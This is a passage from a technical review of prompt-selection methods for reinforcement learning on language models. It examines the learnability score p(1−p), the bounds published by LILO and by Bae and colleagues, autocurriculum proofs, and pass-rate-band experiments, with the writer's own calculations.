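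Learnability determines the multiplier but not g₊ − g₋. Suppose one of eight rollouts on the circle problem reaches 19. The multiplier is then 0.875, however the other seven fail. If they go wrong when they complete the square, the correct and incorrect rollouts differ in the central step of the solution, and the update favors doing that step properly. If they do all the geometry correctly and then add 11 + 6 + 2 wrongly, much of the text is similar in correct and incorrect rollouts, so those parts of the two gradients mostly cancel, and what remains concerns the final sum.

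The difference between the gradients has a precise meaning when we average over many rollouts. The log-probability gradients of all possible rollouts, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, because making every answer more likely at once is impossible. From this it follows that

gradient of p = p(1−p) × (average g₊ − average g₋)

The gradient of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), is ∇p/(p(1−p)). The difference is therefore this gradient, and its length D measures how much a small change in the parameters can shift the model's odds of solving the prompt. Two prompts with p = 0.5 can have very different values of D.

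A small step of size η along this gradient raises the pass rate by about η × [p(1−p)]² × D². If D were the same for every prompt, the gain at p = 0.1 would be only 13% of the gain at p = 0.5, whereas the learnability score at p = 0.1 is 36% of the score at p = 0.5 (0.09 versus 0.25). But there is no general reason for D to be the same, and ranking prompts by p(1−p) alone amounts to assuming that D varies too little to matter.

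### LILO's upper bound on improvement

Foster and colleagues also start from a single gradient step. Let J be the expected reward on the training question and η the learning rate. If the step is small, a first-order approximation gives

improvement in J ≈ η × ‖gradient of J‖²

This first premise treats the update as a step along the true gradient, an average over unlimited rollouts, whereas a real update uses a noisy estimate from 8 or 16 rollouts. The formula also covers improvement only on the question used for training.

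The next part bounds the size of the gradient. Let S be the log-probability gradient of a whole rollout and r its reward. With RLOO's advantage, r − p, the argument runs

‖gradient of J‖² = ‖E[(r − p)S]‖² ≤ E[(r − p)²‖S‖²] = E[‖S‖²] × p(1−p)

The inequality holds because the squared length of an average cannot exceed the average of the squared lengths. The final equality requires that, for any two positions in the rollout, the product of the advantages is uncorrelated with the product of the gradients. It also requires that the reward arrives only at the end, as it does with an ordinary verifier.

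The RLOO bound does not require the second premise, because applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to E[(r − p)S] gives the same final bound without any assumption about correlations. For PPO, whose advantages vary from token to token, Foster and colleagues give a tighter bound that does depend on the premise. Expressing that bound in terms of p(1−p) also requires the gradients to have the same average squared length at every position.

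To use the bound for ranking prompts, we also have to assume that E[‖S‖²] is about the same for all of them. This is less obvious, because the quantity is a sum over tokens, so prompts that elicit longer answers tend to have a higher bound. Foster and colleagues checked whether learnability correlates with this factor on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They report no statistically significant correlation in the table's caption, but mark all six correlations as significant in the table. The correlations lie between −0.05 and −0.02, so the discrepancy hardly matters for the argument.

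The bound is valid, but it is only an upper bound on the improvement from a small step. When learnability is close to zero, the improvement must also be small unless the gradients are exceptionally large. High learnability allows a large improvement but doesn't guarantee any. The theorem therefore gives a reason to drop prompts with p near 0 or 1, but it doesn't give a reason to expect more from a prompt at p = 0.5 than from one at p = 0.3.

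LILO's own result for REINFORCE shows that choosing prompts by an upper bound can be misleading. REINFORCE uses the raw reward as its advantage, so the same argument gives a bound of E[‖S‖²] × p, which rises until p = 1. But the true gradient is the same as for RLOO, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average, and it is zero at p = 1. Choosing prompts to maximize the REINFORCE bound would therefore mean training on problems the model always solves. Foster and colleagues conclude that prioritizing learnability "maximises expected policy improvement", but an upper bound doesn't establish this for either method.

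They concede that the argument changes for standard GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 at every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the factor p(1−p) disappears from the bound. They respond that omitting the division restores the factor, and that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek-R1-Zero worked much better without it. Although the factor disappears from the bound under standard GRPO, the actual update keeps a multiplier of √(p(1−p)), as the group formula shows. Whether a larger D makes up for the small multiplier at extreme pass rates is an empirical question.

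Foster and colleagues also measured the correlation between learnability and the squared length of the gradient. For RLOO it was 0.15 on GSM8K and 0.43 on MATH, and for PPO 0.38 and 0.71. For normalized GRPO, where their argument predicts no dependence, it was 0.13 and not significant on GSM8K, but 0.38 and significant on MATH. The remaining square root would explain the correlation on MATH.

These correlations are weaker support than they seem. When we estimate a gradient from a limited number of rollouts, its squared length includes sampling noise, and with unnormalized advantages that noise also grows with p(1−p). A positive correlation could therefore appear even if the useful part of the gradient were unrelated to learnability. Separating the two would require averaging gradients over a great many rollouts per prompt. Foster and colleagues report that training with LILO reached higher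 accuracy in fewer steps. This is better evidence that the selection helps, at least for the models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that they trained on mathematics.

### A lower bound that fails at its peak

A lower bound would be much more useful because it would guarantee that the model can gain something from a learnable prompt. Bae and colleagues claim to have one. They consider training with a KL penalty of strength β and ask how far the best possible model under that penalty is from the initial model.

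For a reward of 0 or 1, the best model's probabilities come from multiplying the initial model's probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescaling the probabilities of all answers to sum to 1. A strong penalty allows very little change, so with β = 10, a pass rate of 0.5 rises only to 0.525. It rises to 0.73 with β = 1 and above 0.9999 with β = 0.1.

The KL divergence of the initial model from this best model depends only on p and β:

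divergence = log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues derive this exact expression and then claim that, for any β > 0,

divergence ≥ p(1−p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is learnability multiplied by a constant, so it is largest at p = 0.5. Bae and colleagues gave the same inequality in the first version of the paper, from April 2025.

It is easy to check the claim by putting numbers into both formulas. The following values are a direct calculation, not a published result:

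| β | p | Exact divergence | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.70 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.31 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.5 |

The bound holds at p = 0.1 in both cases and fails at 0.5 and 0.9. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the lower bound is almost three times the true value.

Choosing a different β doesn't fix the inequality. At p = 0.5, the exact expression simplifies to log cosh(1/(2β)), which is below the claimed lower bound of 1/(8β²) for every positive β. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, shows that 1/(8β²) is an upper limit on this divergence at every pass rate. The inequality also fails at every β for pass rates between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, it holds if β is large enough. At p = 0.1, it holds with β = 0.1 but fails with β = 0.04, where the exact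 value is 20.2 and the claimed bound is 28.1.

The error comes from an approximation in the appendix, where Bae and colleagues assume that 1/β is much smaller than 1, expand the exponential, and drop all terms of order 1/β³ and beyond. The first dropped term in the exact expansion is p(1−p)(1−2p)/(6β³). It is negative whenever p is above 0.5, so the inequality they state without it isn't true. Their treatment of rewards with several possible values keeps a correction of order 1/β³, but they drop it when they present the 0-or-1 reward as a special case. For rewards that follow a normal distribution, their formula is exact at every β.

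The formula is quite a good approximation for large β. At β = 10, it is within 3% of the exact value for p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. But a large β means a penalty so strong that training barely changes the model. In practice, the penalty is much weaker or absent. The earlier GRPO example used β = 0.04, and *DAPO* has no penalty.

With a weak penalty, the exact divergence doesn't even favor intermediate prompts. Its maximum lies at

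p = β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1)

which is about 0.42 for β = 1 and about 0.1 for β = 0.1, where the divergence reaches 6.70. For smaller β, the peak is at a pass rate almost equal to β itself. At β = 0.04, the prompts with the largest divergence would be those the model solves about one time in 25.

Multiplied by β, the divergence equals the total gain available from training on the prompt, which is the increase in expected reward minus the penalty. At β = 0.1, that gain is 0.67 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, 0.43 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. A prompt the model usually fails scores highest because it has the most room to improve. In the abstract of the conference version, Bae and colleagues (2026) call their result a lower bound on "expected policy improvement", which is most naturally read as this total gain. The model would achieve that gain only at the end of perfect training on the prompt,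 however long that takes. The case for intermediate pass rates depends on how much the model gains per step, and the divergence contains no information about that.

The same paper also includes experiments that compare different pass-rate bands on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The bound's failure doesn't undermine these experiments, which have to be judged on their results.

### A coin flip, a guess and an irrelevant puzzle

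Under these formulas, a prompt can have high learnability even if training on it teaches the model nothing useful. Three simple cases show how this happens, and in each one the problem is in g₊ − g₋.

Foster and colleagues give the most extreme case, the question "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" The model will be right half the time, so the prompt gets the maximum score of 0.25. If the verifier flips a new coin for every rollout, the reward is independent of the answer, so correct and incorrect rollouts have the same average gradient and D is zero. Individual groups will still produce nonzero updates, because the correct and incorrect rollouts in a small sample differ by chance. With eight rollouts, dynamic sampling would keep this prompt more than 99% of the time, and each resulting update would add noise.

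An RLVR dataset, however, usually stores one fixed reference answer for each prompt. If the stored answer is "heads", the model can learn to say "heads" to this question, and its pass rate will climb to 1. The gradient is real and the LILO theorem holds, but the model has memorized an arbitrary fact and will do no better on other coin flips.

Unreliable tests can give a problem high learnability even when the model has nothing left to learn from it. Suppose a programming problem's test suite rejects half of all correct programs at random, perhaps because of a time limit on a busy machine. A model that always writes a correct program then has a pass rate of 0.5, which gives the highest possible learnability. If the best attainable pass rate is m instead of 1, and a model succeeds by writing a correct program that the test then accepts, the multiplier changes from p(1−p) to p(1 − p/m). With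 m = 0.5, this is zero at p = 0.5 and largest at p = 0.25. Making this correction requires knowing m, which can't be determined from a log of pass rates.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions is a more common problem. If a model knows nothing and guesses evenly among four options, its pass rate is 0.25 and the question's learnability is 0.1875, or 75% of the maximum. With two options, the learnability is 0.25, the maximum. A difficult open question that the model solves a quarter or half of the time gets the same scores.

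Suppose the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and guesses among four options in the rest. Its pass rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and its learnability is 0.22. If the same problem required a free numerical answer that is practically impossible to guess, the pass rate would be 0.1 and the learnability 0.09. The multiple-choice version scores more than twice as high for the same skill, but 69% of its correct rollouts are lucky guesses, and the update also reinforces any faulty reasoning that preceded them.

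Guessing gives a gradient that doesn't average out to zero, unlike the fresh coin flip. If the right option is C, correct rollouts end in C and most incorrect ones end in another letter, so the update makes C more likely on this question. If the right letters are evenly spread across the dataset, any general preference for one letter should roughly cancel out, but the model can still memorize the letter for each question. *DAPO* converts answers to whole numbers, which avoids most of this because a model is unlikely to guess 19.

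The last case is a perfectly good prompt that has nothing to do with the goal. Say the developers want a model that is better at competition geometry, and the training set includes word puzzles in which the model has to rearrange letters. The puzzles have unambiguous answers, nobody can guess them, and the model solves half. It can certainly learn to solve more. To first order, a small step on one puzzle changes performance on the geometry problems by

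η × p(1−p) × (g₊ − g₋) · (gradient of geometry performance)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which measures how far two directions agree, scaled by their lengths. If the directions are unrelated, the inner product is about zero and the puzzle contributes nothing to geometry. If they conflict, it is negative, and a higher learnability makes the damage *worse*. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure whether a question is worth learning, for instance because it is relevant to the test set.

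A model can learn its training prompts much better than the skill they are meant to teach, even when the training and test questions come from the same source. In LILO's experiments on GSM8K, accuracy approached 95% on the training questions but stayed below 60% on the test questions, and selecting for learnability did not change the ratio between the two.

p(1−p) is still useful. It probably works best in a carefully checked collection of mathematics problems with free-form answers, where the model passes or fails few prompts by chance and most prompts are relevant to the test. Researchers have mostly tested it on such collections. It deserves less trust in a mixed collection, where a high score can result from a broken verifier or an answer that is easy to guess.

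### Proofs about choosing prompts from the model's own results

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) make another theoretical case for adaptive selection, one that doesn't use p(1−p). They study what they call *autocurriculum*, in which a model's own results determine which prompts it trains on. They ask how many worked solutions or rollouts a learner needs to reach an accuracy of 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the developer will accept.

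Their method adapts *boosting*, a classical technique for combining many mediocre predictors into a good one. In each round, the verifier checks which prompts the models trained so far get right. The algorithm weights each prompt by how many of the models succeed on it, draws a small training set according to those weights, and trains a new model until it is right on about three-quarters of prompts drawn this way. At the end, the models vote and the most common answer wins. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, because with the right weights each new model corrects more errors in the vote than it introduces.

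The weighting somewhat resembles a preference for intermediate difficulty. By the formula, a prompt's weight is the probability that one more correct vote will decide the final majority, assuming that each later model is right three times out of four. Prompts get little weight if a correct majority is nearly certain, or if so many models have failed them that the vote is probably lost. Halfway through the sequence of models, the weight is greatest for prompts that about a quarter of the models so far get right. However, the formula counts successes across different models, not across repeated rollouts by one model.

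Rajaraman and colleagues prove results for two settings. In the first, a teacher can supply a complete worked solution for any prompt. In the second, which represents RLVR, there is no teacher, only a reference model that sometimes finds the correct solution. Let d be a measure of how complex the class of possible models is, and let C describe how rarely the reference model succeeds: on every prompt, it produces the correct reasoning with a probability of at least 1/C. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the costs are:

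| Setting | What the cost counts | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher available | Worked solutions | d/ε | d |
| Reference model and verifier | Rollouts | d × C/ε | d × C + d/ε |

Selection saves rollouts in the second row because finding a correct solution takes about C rollouts, while checking whether the current models already solve a prompt takes only a few. Without selection, the learner spends about C rollouts on every prompt, but with selection it does so only for the small training sets and spends a few rollouts on each remaining prompt.

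Suppose the reference model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the target is 99% accuracy. The formulas give 100,000 × d rollouts without selection and 1,100 × d with it, about 90 times fewer. This overstates the reduction to expect in practice because the formulas omit some factors. With selection, the number of rounds is a constant multiple of 16 × ln(1/ε), which is about 74 here, and each round has to collect its own correct solutions. The baseline has hidden factors too, so the example doesn't establish a ratio. The theorem describes how the number of rollouts grows as C and 1/ε become large.

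Rajaraman and colleagues need no assumption about the distribution or difficulty of the prompts, which is unusual for results of this kind. The other assumptions are demanding:

- Some model in the class answers every prompt correctly, and the verifier makes no mistakes.
- For the RLVR result, each prompt has a single correct answer, and every model in the class is deterministic, so it always gives the same response to the same prompt.
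- The training procedure finds the model in the class that fits the selected solutions best, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee.
- The reference model stays fixed, and training proceeds in batches instead of through continual updates like those in GRPO.

The output is a vote among many models, but an RLVR developer normally wants a single model. Rajaraman and colleagues have a result for models that answer with some randomness, but only in the setting with a teacher. It gives a weaker guarantee, that accuracy is at least 60% on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. If every prompt has a unique answer, sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer then raises this accuracy.

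Rajaraman and colleagues describe *DAPO*'s filter as a heuristic version of the same principle. The description fits how the filter handles prompts the model already solves, which both procedures filter out. But *DAPO* also discards groups in which every rollout is wrong, while the boosting algorithm starts from prompts the current models get wrong and samples from the reference model until it finds a correct rollout.

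The theorem also doesn't support using learnability as a score. The algorithm trains deterministic models, which have a pass rate of 0 or 1 on every prompt, so p(1−p) is zero across the whole dataset, yet selection still saves rollouts. The proof depends on the reference model solving the failed prompts at a rate of at least 1/C, and the method abandons prompts where the rate is lower.

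## Pass-rate bands and curricula

Published rules for selecting prompts of medium difficulty differ in when they measure the pass rate and in whether they discard other prompts or only sample them less often.

### Three prompts under each rule

A *pass-rate band* sets a lower and an upper limit on the measured pass rate. With groups of eight rollouts, a band from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps groups with three, four or five correct and rejects the rest.

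An *online* band applies this test at every step to new rollouts from the current model, while an *offline* band applies it once, before training, to fix the training set. Both select the same kinds of prompts at first, but their selections diverge as the model improves. If training raises the pass rate of the hardest prompts from 0.1 to 0.5, an online band starts to include them, but an offline band has already excluded nearly all of them. If the pass rate of the middle prompts rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the offline set still contains them, although two-thirds of their groups are now uniform.

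LILO ranks prompts by measured learnability instead of setting pass-rate limits. It generates rollouts for four times as many prompts as it needs and keeps the top quarter.

Some rules deliberately favor hard prompts. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) keeps a prompt only if at least one rollout succeeds and at least half fail. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) sets no cutoffs and instead samples prompts in proportion to 1−p, where p is the prompt's tracked success rate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* also weights prompts, but favors those with success rates near 50%, using a weight of √(p(1−p)) + 0.05. The constant keeps every prompt in circulation, even one that the model always solves.

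This is the make-up of a large batch under each rule, by direct calculation. The two weighted rules are assumed to know p exactly:

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Drop uniform groups | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| Band from 0.3 to 0.7 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Top quarter by learnability | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| At least one right, at least half wrong | 47% | 52% | 0.4% |
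| In proportion to 1−p | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| In proportion to √(p(1−p)) + 0.05 | 28% | 44% | 28% |

A fixed easy-to-hard schedule changes the order of the prompts but not their share, so it doesn't fit in the table. It starts with prompts that have a pass rate of 0.9, moves on to those at 0.5 and ends with those at 0.1, which may have become easier by then. Such a schedule usually relies on labels, such as the school grade or competition a problem comes from, so it works only as well as those labels match how hard the problems are for the model.

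The band and the ranking look identical here, but they behave differently once most prompts are easy. Suppose every prompt in the dataset has reached a pass rate of 0.9. The band then accepts only 4% of groups, so it requires generating about 26 for each one kept. The ranking still requires only four, because it always keeps the best quarter. This makes its compute use predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the groups it keeps are useful for training. At a pass rate of 0.99, only 8% of groups of eight are mixed, so about two-thirds of the selected quarter would be uniform.

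Sampling in proportion to 1−p has a different weakness, which the three prompts don't show. It gives the most weight to prompts the model can never solve. Adding an equal number of prompts with p = 0 to the dataset would fill 40% of the batch with prompts that contribute nothing to the correctness update.

### Sixteen runs with a 3-billion-parameter model

Bae and colleagues trained one model in sixteen ways, varying how they selected or ordered the prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,107 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO for 256 steps on mathematics problems, with 16 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt. When an online rule rejected a prompt's group of rollouts, the system generated more groups until it had 16, so the batch size stayed constant.

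The score is the average accuracy on five sets of test problems: MATH500, AIME, AMC, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. It was 20.2% before reinforcement learning and 26.3% after plain GRPO. The two-sided online bands all did better. The third column of the table is a calculation of their cost, assuming that pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes every count from 0 to 16 equally likely:

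| Band | Accepted counts out of 16 | Groups generated per group kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 0 to 16 | 1.0 | 26.3 |
| Uniform groups dropped | 1 to 15 | 1.1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 to 14 | 1.3 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4 to 12 | 1.9 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 5 to 11 | 2.4 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7 to 9 | 5.7 | 29.9 |

The average of 27.3 reported for dropping uniform groups is probably an error. The five scores are 60.8, 3.3, 31.3, 18.0 and 27.3, which average 28.1, and the printed average repeats the last score. With the corrected figure, dropping uniform groups accounts for about half of the total improvement over plain GRPO, and narrowing the band to 0.3–0.7 adds another 1.9 points.

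With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 39.6 for plain GRPO, 39.9 for dropping uniform groups and 41.8 for the band from 0.3 to 0.7. The band therefore adds 1.9 points over dropping uniform groups at both model sizes, which is the best evidence in the paper that a band does more than dynamic sampling. However, the band also needs about twice as many rollouts per update under the assumption in the table.

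The larger gain of "up to +12%" in the abstract is the 7B model's improvement on AMC over the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, from 34.9 to 47.0. Plain GRPO reached 42.2, so the band accounts for 4.8 points of the gain. The 3B model's ten-point gain on AIME is measured against plain GRPO, but it amounts to three more problems out of 30, and it comes from the 0.1–0.9 band, which did not have the best average.

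Without repeated runs or error bars, it is hard to tell how much of a one- or two-point difference is due to chance. Each problem on the 3B model's AIME test is worth 3.3 points. If the model answers every problem once, randomness in sampling the answers gives a five-benchmark average a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such averages a standard deviation of about 2 points. Variation between training runs adds to this.

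The paper accidentally demonstrates this. Its main table gives the 0.3–0.7 band a score of 64.6% on MATH500, but its breakdown by difficulty level implies 61.6%. For plain GRPO, both give 57.2%. Bae and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which a second round of sampling could have caused. According to the breakdown, the band gained almost eight points over plain GRPO on problems at levels 3 and 4 out of 5. It gained only 1.5 points at level 5 and lost almost five at level 1, and each of those two changes amounts to two problems.

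Offline selection gave smaller gains. Bae and colleagues used a 0.2–0.8 band and measured pass rates beforehand with either the 3B model itself or a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then trained on the selected problems, either in no special order or from easy to hard:

| Model that measured difficulty | Selected only | Selected and ordered |
|---|---|---|
| The 3B model before training | 26.3 | 26.7 |
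| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4 | 27.8 |

The same band scored 29.8 when applied online. The 7B model's difficulty estimates were better than the 3B model's own for choosing the 3B model's offline training set, plausibly because that set has to last for the whole run and the 7B model's estimates suit the 3B model better once it has improved. The problems selected by the online band were easier for the 7B model than for the 3B model before training, but harder for the 7B model than for the 3B model after training.

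Those batches also show that an online band produces a curriculum without difficulty labels. The model in training failed about half of its attempts on every batch, as the band requires. But when Bae and colleagues gave the batches to the fixed checkpoints from before and after training, both failed more often on the later ones, so the band selected harder problems as the model improved.

All the two-sided bands surpassed plain GRPO's best validation reward in fewer steps. The narrowest band, 0.4–0.6, needed the fewest, less than half as many as plain GRPO, and reached the highest reward. The filtered runs also passed plain GRPO's best in less wall-clock time, but the narrowest band took longer overall because it needed so many extra rollouts to fill a batch. Even a prompt with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 falls outside that band's range of 7 to 9 correct rollouts 45% of the time. *CurES*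 argues more broadly that simple filters that accept only a narrow range of prompts waste a great deal of computation.

The small batch probably makes filtering look more valuable than it would in a larger system, because losing the same proportion of groups does more harm when there are few to begin with. If half of 16 groups are uniform, only eight are left to estimate the gradient, compared with 256 in *DAPO*'s batch of 512.

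### The puzzle of the one-sided filters

Six of the sixteen runs filtered from one side only, and all six did worse than plain GRPO:

| Groups kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All except uniform failures | 24.9 |
| More than 20% correct | 25.9 |
| More than 40% correct | 23.8 |
| All except uniform successes | 24.2 |
| Less than 80% correct | 24.8 |
| Less than 60% correct | 25.8 |

Dropping only the all-failure groups lowered the average score by 1.4 points relative to plain GRPO, and dropping only the all-success groups lowered it by 2.1. Dropping both raised it by one point using the printed average, or 1.8 using the corrected one. The losses are surprising because neither kind of group gives a correctness signal, so dropping either kind and refilling the batch should help a little, and dropping both should help more.

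Luck can't easily explain the whole pattern. All five two-sided runs beat all six one-sided runs, and if the type of filter made no difference, the chance of that ordering would be 1 in 462. But luck could explain where plain GRPO ranks, because Bae and colleagues ran it only once. If that run scored a point or two too high by chance, the one-sided filters neither helped nor did any real harm.

The number of mixed groups in each batch partly explains the remaining results. Suppose that 30% of groups are uniform failures, 20% are uniform successes and 50% are mixed. A batch of 16 then contains 8 mixed groups under plain GRPO, about 11 if uniform failures are filtered out, 10 if uniform successes are, and 16 if both are. This explains why the two-sided filters succeeded and why stricter one-sided filters didn't do much better, since they discard some mixed groups but keep one kind of uniform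 group. By this count, however, plain GRPO should have come last, and it actually came in between.

Bae and colleagues filtered problems by correctness alone, but computed advantages from a total reward that also included format and language. Each of the three components was worth up to one point. The format score depended, for example, on whether the reasoning was inside the right tags and whether the answer ended properly. The language score was the share of characters in a response that were letters, symbols or spaces, and was intended to discourage mixing languages.

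Sixteen correct answers can therefore still differ slightly in their language scores, and GRPO turns that small difference into a full-strength update, as it does with a small length penalty. In plain GRPO, half the groups in the example above would train the model only on style. A two-sided filter removes all of these groups. This could be why the filter helps, in which case the improvement has less to do with difficulty than the paper suggests.

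The format reward alone doesn't explain the result either. One-sided filtering reduces the share of style-only groups from 50% to 29% or 38%, so it should also help somewhat. It could hurt only if all-correct and all-wrong groups push the model's style in different directions and roughly offset each other in plain GRPO. That is conceivable, because wrong answers often hit the length limit and lose format points for not ending properly, while correct answers are mostly formatted correctly. The paper has no measurements that would test this.

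Plain GRPO may have had a lucky run, and the two-sided filters may have gained from having more mixed groups and fewer updates on style. This is more likely than Bae and colleagues' explanation that two-sided filtering balances reinforcement of good answers against punishment of bad ones. The advantages in every group sum to zero, so a one-sided filter doesn't upset that balance in any obvious way. Repeating the four basic runs several times with a correctness-only reward would settle most of the question.

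### LILO's gains and their cost

In most of LILO's experiments, a training step begins with 256 candidate questions and eight rollouts for each. The algorithm measures the learnability of every candidate and keeps the 64 with the highest values. It then trains on the 512 rollouts it already has for those questions and discards the other 1,536.

Foster and colleagues tested this with three algorithms. Besides GRPO and PPO, they used VinePPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with extra rollouts from intermediate points in an answer. The PPO and VinePPO runs trained Rho-Math-1B, and the GRPO run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a collection of 57,000 problems called ORZ57K. The middle column gives the ratio of steps needed to reach the best test accuracy of the run without LILO:

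| Algorithm and training set | Reduction in steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 2.5 times | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO, GSM8K | 1.9 times | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO, MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 1.5 times | 35.5% → 37.1% |

LILO did better in all five comparisons, with final gains of 1.6 to 2.7 points. With LILO, the models trained on MATH also scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher on two collections they had not seen, CollegeMath and OlympiadBench. Foster and colleagues didn't have the compute for repeated runs, so these results have no error bars either.

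Reducing the number of training steps can reduce training time by a much smaller factor if each step takes longer. In the PPO set-up, generating rollouts took 20 seconds per step and training took 200, so quadrupling generation lengthened a step from 220 to 280 seconds. At that step length, a 2.5-fold reduction in steps becomes about a 2-fold reduction in time, and a 1.9-fold reduction becomes 1.5-fold. VinePPO already generates so many rollouts that LILO adds only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

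GRPO, which most of the field uses, is the less favorable case. In the GRPO run described earlier, generation took 73% of the time, so four times as many rollouts would make each step about 3.2 times as long. Cutting the number of steps by a factor of 1.5 would still leave training more than twice as slow. Foster and colleagues propose a method that uses fewer rollouts, starting with two per question and adding more for the promising questions. It produced batches of nearly the same learnability with no more rollouts than ordinary training uses, but they didn't report a training run with it.

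They did include the control missing from most tests of dynamic sampling. They trained PPO on all the rollouts that LILO would have generated, either from four times as many questions or with four times as many rollouts per question. These runs could reach accuracy similar to LILO's, but took much longer because they processed four times as many rollouts in the training phase. That result agrees with the earlier calculation for larger GRPO batches. The discarded rollouts would have done little harm, and the main benefit of selection in this experiment was the time saved by not training on them.

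LILO has more trouble finding good questions late in training. On GSM8K, VinePPO solved nearly 95% of training questions, and the best quarter of the candidates no longer had consistently high learnability. Foster and colleagues doubled the candidate pool to eight times the batch size, which provided enough high-learnability questions again and improved the results. The problem was milder on MATH, where accuracy was much lower. The selected questions also became harder during training, as they did under the online band. On MATH, their reference solutions grew longer, even though LILO doesn't use those solutions.

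Foster and colleagues found that a stock of learnable questions had to be refreshed at every training step to prevent overfitting. They drew half of each batch from the stock, and the model overfitted to the questions in it when they refreshed it every 50, 10 or 5 steps. Keeping the same stock for several steps would save rollouts, and an earlier method for simulated robots did this. Foster and colleagues' experiment used a few thousand questions and a 1-billion-parameter model, so a longer interval might work with a much larger dataset.

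A model can have many training questions with pass rates near p = 0.5 and still gain little from training on them. This happened with Oat-Zero-1.5B, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. It still answered many of its training questions correctly only some of the time, so LILO could easily fill batches with high-learnability questions, but test accuracy barely changed. Foster and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old solutions while learning new ones.

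### ReNCE and the harder half

The asymmetric band in ReNCE resembles one of the failed one-sided filters, "less than 60% correct", but that filter kept groups with no correct rollouts. Zhang and Stratos deliberately exclude those groups and keep only groups with one to four correct rollouts out of eight. They also permanently remove a prompt once more than 80% of its rollouts succeed, a practice called retiring.

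ReNCE applies the band to a different learning objective. It splits a group into the rollouts with the highest reward and the rest, then trains the model to distinguish each of the best rollouts from all the lower-reward ones. The score for this choice is based on how much more probable the rollout has become since the model generated it. ReNCE doesn't use relative advantages, but a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward is still useless because there is nothing to contrast.

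The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a combination of the *DAPO* and MATH training problems, and six mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and Stratos tested the band with their own objective and with *DAPO*'s:

| Groups kept | ReNCE | *DAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 correct out of 8 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| 1 to 4 correct out of 8 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

The asymmetric band raised ReNCE's average by 4.1 points but didn't improve *DAPO*'s. Without the band, ReNCE improved early in training, then got worse. Zhang and Stratos suspect that groups with many correct rollouts give a weak and noisy contrast, whereas *DAPO*'s advantages already adjust for how rare an error is. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the algorithm, and a developer who uses GRPO or *DAPO* shouldn't expect the same gain.

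The size of that gain is uncertain. About two-thirds of it comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each and where scores rose by 8.3 points. With *DAPO*, the same change of band raised the AIME 2025 score by 7.5 points and lowered the AIME 2024 score by 5. Swings of that size on such small tests are weak evidence by themselves, even with four attempts per problem.

The rule as the paper states it also has a flaw. It counts a rollout as "positive" if it has the highest reward in its group, even if its answer is wrong. A wrong answer gets 0.1 if it appears in the required box and 0 otherwise. If all eight rollouts give boxed wrong answers, they tie for the highest reward, so the positive ratio is 1 and the algorithm marks the prompt as mastered and removes it permanently. If four wrong answers are boxed and four are not, the group passes the filter and training reinforces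 the boxed wrong answers. The released code may prevent this, but if it follows the printed algorithm, the band excludes some of the hardest prompts along with the easiest.

### Kimi k1.5 and other technical reports

Kimi k1.5 measures the difficulty of each prompt before training by having a fine-tuned version of the model answer it ten times, at a relatively high sampling temperature so that the answers vary more. It uses the pass rate to remove most of the trivial prompts. Training then moves from easier to harder tasks, based on the grade and difficulty labels that came with the data. Kimi k1.5 also samples problems in proportion to 1−p, where p is the model's pass rate on a problem, so the model practices more on the problems it does worst on.

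The argument for starting with easy tasks is that an untrained model rarely solves very hard ones. The argument for sampling prompts by 1−p, where p is the pass rate, is that the model should work on its weaknesses. The two approaches conflict early in training, when many prompts have a pass rate near zero and 1−p sampling favors them. The easy-to-hard schedule may make 1−p sampling workable by keeping the hardest of those prompts out of the pool until the model has some chance of solving them.

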